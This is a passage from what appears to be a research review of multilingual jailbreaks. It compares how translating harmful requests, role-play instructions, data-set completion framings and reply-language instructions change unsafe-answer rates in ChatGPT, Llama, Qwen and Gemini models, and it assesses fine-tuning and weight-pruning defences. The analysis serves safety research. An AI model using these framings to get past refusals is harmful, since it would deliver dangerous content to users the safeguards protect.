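| 97% | 99.0% | 2.0 points | About 800 |

A researcher who tested 30 prompts and started from 97% compliance would see at most one more success after changing the language, and might conclude that the language made no difference. The same problem arises when compliance starts near zero, because a language that cuts the odds of compliance to a third of their original value can then lower the rate only slightly.

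A ceiling effect doesn't explain the results for ChatGPT and GPT-4. With role play in English, GPT-4's rate was 28%, which left plenty of room for an increase. ChatGPT's was 72%, and multiplying the odds gives a predicted rate of 98%, but the observed rate was 81%, well below the ceiling.

With role play, ChatGPT's rates of unsafe answers were between 80.0% and 83.5% in eight of the nine languages. Since 99.4% of the questions got an unsafe answer in at least one language, these similar rates don't mean that about a sixth of the questions could never get one.

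### The same test on newer models

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, repeated both conditions on three open models, with the same nine languages and role-play instruction. They used a different set of harmful requests, translated with Google Translate. An automatic classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to replies that were both willing and specific. These are the average scores for the unmodified models.

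| Model and prompt | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, request alone | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.105 | 0.107 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with role play | 0.254 | 0.277 | 0.223 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, request alone | 0.088 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, with role play | 0.039 | 0.158 | 0.185 | 0.143 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, request alone | 0.095 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
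| Qwen2.5-32B, with role play | 0.171 | 0.434 | 0.325 | 0.309 |

Llama behaved much as ChatGPT had. Its score in the low-resource languages was four times its English score when the request came alone, but slightly lower than its English score with role play. All of Llama's scores are far below 1, which is further evidence that an instruction can eliminate differences between languages even when scores are not near the maximum. The score also depends on how specific an answer is, so less specific answers in low-resource languages could have offset some weakening of refusals.

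The two Qwen models showed the opposite pattern. Translating the request alone lowered their scores, but translating it and adding role play roughly doubled the 32B model's score and quadrupled the 14B model's, compared with role play in English.

A possible reason is that the role-play instruction was already well known in 2023, and Qwen's developers may have trained the models to refuse it, mostly with English questions attached. That would explain why adding it to English questions more than halved the 14B model's score, from 0.088 to 0.039. Pairing the instruction with a translated question would then create a combination that the training had missed. If so, the failure involves mismatched generalization as well as competing objectives, even though the instruction was always in English. The published results can't confirm this without Qwen's training data.

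Language may matter less when an attacker spreads a request over several messages. *Helpful to a Fault* tested three models as agents, using automatically planned conversations of this kind. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference between English and six other languages. Urdu and Telugu, the two lowest-resource languages, were rarely among the languages with the most harmful results for any of the models. These results held when the plans were written in the target language instead of English.

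### Translating the instruction as well

The role-play results so far all used an English instruction. When Deng and colleagues translated it into the language of each question, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%. The fall was largest in the low-resource languages and smallest in the high-resource ones. Deng and colleagues think ChatGPT didn't fully understand the translated instruction. That seems plausible, because an instruction can compete with refusal only if the model understands it.

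Google Translate could also have garbled the role-play instruction. Short questions translated by machine got slightly more unsafe answers (11.15%) than those translated by humans (10.19%), so machine translation did not make them less effective. But a long instruction has more places for errors, and a mistranslated ban on apologies may no longer tell the model not to apologize.

In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by using human translators and a language that models handle well. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni on 363 harmful prompts in American English and Mexican Spanish. Each prompt already used a jailbreak strategy, such as role play, persuasion or refusal suppression, and the translators translated the whole prompt into Spanish. Nine native speakers of each language rated the replies. For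 text-only prompts, the table gives the share of ratings in which the rater found any harm in the reply.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 10.5% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 33.3% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 36.4% |

Role play was substantially less effective in Spanish across the four models. Poor comprehension probably doesn't explain this in these models, so translation can apparently weaken a framing even when the model understands it.

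Ford and colleagues attribute this to safety training that tunes models to the rhetoric of English jailbreaks. But a model that had learned to recognise such rhetoric only in English should be easier to fool in Spanish. Their explanation works only if training also made models more responsive to English rhetoric. Instruction tuning might do that if most of its examples are in English, because the model may then follow English instructions more readily. In Spanish, the model would then be less inclined both to follow the instruction and to refuse, and the result would depend on which tendency weakened more.

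Every prompt in the study used a strategy, so there are no plain questions for comparison. The study can show that role play lost more of its effect than another strategy did when the language changed, but not how role play in Spanish compares with a plain Spanish question. The separate panels also make the rates in the table hard to compare across languages, since the Spanish speakers may have been stricter or more lenient overall. This matters less for comparisons between strategies, because the same people rated them.

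### Changing only the language of the answer

A reply-language instruction leaves the rest of the prompt in English. *MULTIVERSE* (Jin, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) describes a system with a similar option. It automatically places harmful questions inside fictional worlds, and the language of the fiction is one of the features it can change.

In a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a natural language other than English raised the success rate by at least 10%. In a separate test on Llama-2-70B, an instruction to begin with harmless content, which Jin and colleagues class as a case of competing objectives, raised the success rate by 82%.

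The instruction appears to have a much larger effect than the language, but the two figures come from different models. The language result shows that naming another language can increase compliance further when a fictional framing already produces it, at least on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both tests used only 50 harmful requests, and neither measured the effect of the language without the fictional framing.

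The most direct and most recent test of this kind is *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (Addagada, 2026). Addagada tried 60 harmful requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Half came from the general benchmark HarmBench, and half concerned financial crime, such as money laundering and evading sanctions. Addagada disguised each request as a missing entry in a data set that the model had to complete, then kept the English wording of this framing fixed and added an instruction to write the entry in Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

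| Model and requests | Plain English request | Framing, English answer | Spanish answer | Hindi answer | Arabic answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, general | 3.4 | 80.0 | 72.4 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| Flash, general | 0.0 | 89.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 69.0 |
| Flash-Lite, financial | 6.7 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 69.0 | 100.0 |
| Flash, financial | 0.0 | 100.0 | 62.1 | 60.0 | 33.3 |

Eleven of the twelve results for other languages are below the English result for the same model and requests. Five of those drops are large enough to stand out individually. Addagada lists four, leaving out Flash-Lite's Hindi result on financial requests, where successes fell from 29 out of 30 to 20 out of 29. Success rates were generally lower in languages with less text, but Arabic's was higher than Hindi's on Flash-Lite. None of the three other languages is low-resource by Deng and colleagues' measure.

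### Weaker answers or more refusals

Addagada proposes two causes for the drops, the main one being the relevance curse. The framing already prevents most refusals, so changing the language has few left to remove and mostly makes the answers less specific. The judge counted an answer as a success only if it was on-topic, specific and usable, so a vague answer in Hindi would fail.

*IndicSafeEval* found a similar pattern with persuasive prompts. A Llama-based model trained mainly on Hindi and English gave harmful answers to 68.3% of them in Hindi, 26.2% in Bengali and 23.2% in Punjabi. The researchers warn that low rates may reflect the model's poor command of a language rather than greater safety.

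The second proposed cause is that asking for another language can itself trigger a refusal. When asked for Spanish or Arabic on the financial requests, Flash replied in English 78% to 89% of the time. If that range held for the 30 replies in the Arabic condition, at most about seven were in Arabic, yet successes fell by 20, the largest drop in the study. Most of that drop must then have come from English replies that the judge marked as failures, which poor Arabic can't explain. The calculation is rough, because the language check covered only 222 replies and probably came from a smaller repeat of the experiment.

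Addagada interprets those English replies as refusals or deflections but doesn't count them separately. If they were refusals, adding a harmless language instruction made the model less likely to answer, which is the opposite of the effect expected from competing objectives. Nawal and colleagues also found more refusals when they required answers in Igbo or Swahili. An unexpected request for Arabic in an English data task may look suspicious, or it may make the model more sensitive to what it is about to write.

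A simpler reason may be that an instruction to write the last entry in Arabic breaks the pattern that the framing relies on, a series of completed English entries that the model tends to continue. Wei and colleagues' account covers this case because it includes the model's tendency to continue text plausibly as well as its tendency to follow instructions. Both tendencies can work against refusal, but they can also conflict with each other, and the model may then fall back on its usual behaviour.

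The Hindi results best support the explanation that success rates fell because the answers got worse. The model used the requested language in 90% of the Hindi replies checked, compared with 73% for Arabic and 67% for Spanish, and the Hindi success rate fell by at least 16 points in all four rows of the table. But we don't know how many of those failures were vague answers and how many were refusals in Hindi. Giving the models harmless data tasks in Hindi, with the same framing and judge, would show how much answer quality drops when they have no reason to refuse.

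### How much the Gemini results can carry

The paper is a first draft by one independent researcher, who calls it a pilot. Each percentage comes from about 30 requests, each sent once. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded its own replies as well as Flash-Lite's, which could introduce bias, although a DeepSeek model agreed with 93% of its 377 verdicts in the repeat run. No person checked the grades.

Addagada relies on a sign test, in which 11 drops out of 12 would have a probability of about 0.003 if rises and falls were equally likely. But the 12 comparisons aren't independent, because three languages are compared with each English result. If that result happened to be high, all three languages would look worse. Averaging the three languages for each combination of model and request type gives four drops out of four, which has a probability of 1 in 16.

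The 100% ceiling weakens the test further. Three of the comparisons start from 30 successes out of 30, so the rate could only fall or stay the same. Three more start from 29 out of 30, so they could gain at most one success. This ceiling can hide increases and bias the count towards drops, but it can't explain a drop from 100% to 33%.

Both models come from Google, and other companies' models may start from very different rates. According to Addagada, the study that introduced the framing had a success rate of at most 24% on GPT-5.4 and no success on six of the ten OpenAI models it tested. GPT-5.4 might suit this question better, because its rate has clear room to rise or fall.

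The most important missing condition is a plain request with an instruction about the reply language, because d can't be calculated without it. For example, on Flash-Lite's general requests, adding the Hindi instruction to the framing cut the odds of success from 4 to 0.88, which multiplied them by about 0.22. If the same instruction also multiplies the odds by about 0.22 for a plain request, there is no interaction, and asking for Hindi makes success less likely with or without the framing.

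Even adding the missing condition wouldn't settle the question for these requests. Only 3.4% of the plain English ones succeeded, and the same factor would reduce that to about 0.8%, a drop too small to measure with 30 prompts. A useful test would need requests that the model answers perhaps a third of the time without any framing. The English condition would also need its own instruction to write in English, and it is unclear from the paper whether it had one.

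### Whether one remedy works on both

If poor language coverage and a competing instruction are separate causes, fixing one may do little about the other. Deng and colleagues have some evidence on this from an attempted fix. They had ChatGPT write examples of harmful and harmless requests with suitable replies and translate them into nine languages, then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the results. In a follow-up, they varied the share of examples that were refusals and tested each version on a sample of the harmful questions. The last column gives average accuracy on two multilingual tests of general ability.

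| Share of refusal examples | Safe replies, question alone | Safe replies, with role play | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.3% | 37.0% | 46.7% |
| 30% | 93.0% | 34.0% | 41.4% |
| 70% | 95.3% | 69.0% | 40.8% |
| 100% | 97.7% | 83.7% | 35.3% |

When 30% of the training examples were refusals, safe replies rose by 11 points for questions alone but didn't improve for questions with role play. We would expect this if the training filled a gap in language coverage but didn't reduce the competition from the role-play instruction. With more refusals, the instruction also became much less effective, though general accuracy fell. The same kind of training could therefore counter the instruction, but it took more refusals than countering the languages did.

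Orgad and colleagues intervened directly on the weights. They collected harmful answers to the English requests in AdvBench from versions of each model whose refusals they had disabled. They then scored every weight W by its contribution to those answers:

$$I(W)=\mathbb{E}\left[W\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\right],\qquad L=-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{request})$$

L is low when the model assigns a high probability to the harmful answer. The score estimates how much L would fall if the researchers set the weight W to zero. A negative score means L would rise, so the weight helps produce harmful answers. The researchers pruned (set to zero) the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

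Pruning suppressed harmful answers in both conditions taken from Deng and colleagues. The scores, averaged over English and the nine other languages, changed as follows.

| Model | Request alone | After pruning | With role play | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.085 | 0.005 | 0.238 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.064 | 0.011 | 0.150 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.066 | 0.017 | 0.337 | 0.002 |

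Orgad and colleagues selected the weights using answers to English requests, yet removing them worked in all ten languages. The models therefore seem to use some of the same weights to produce harmful answers whether the prompt contains a translated question or a role-play instruction. Such overlap isn't guaranteed. When they instead filled the prompt with 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complied, pruning reduced Llama's score by only 44%.

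The result doesn't support the idea that the two explanations describe a single cause. Competing objectives and mismatched generalization are both explanations of why a model fails to refuse, while the pruned weights help it write the harmful answer after it has failed to refuse. If two different failures both lead to that step, disabling it blocks the harmful answer in both cases.

The steps aren't perfectly separate, because pruning also made the models refuse more often, including on harmless questions about finance. Some of the removed weights evidently suppress refusals. More frequent refusals could account for part of the improvement on these translated requests, but not for all of pruning's effect. In other tests, the researchers also disabled refusal, and the pruned models still produced far fewer harmful answers, often writing incoherent text instead.

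To learn whether the failures have separate causes, a researcher would have to intervene before the answer begins. Wang and colleagues restored many refusals of translated questions by adding the refusal direction to a model's internal states. Nobody appears to have compared how much of that direction is needed to restore refusals of a Bengali question, an English question with role play, and a Bengali question with role play. If the combination needed about as much as the other two added together, translation and role play would be weakening refusal separately. If it needed no more than the larger of the two, they would be acting through the same weakness.
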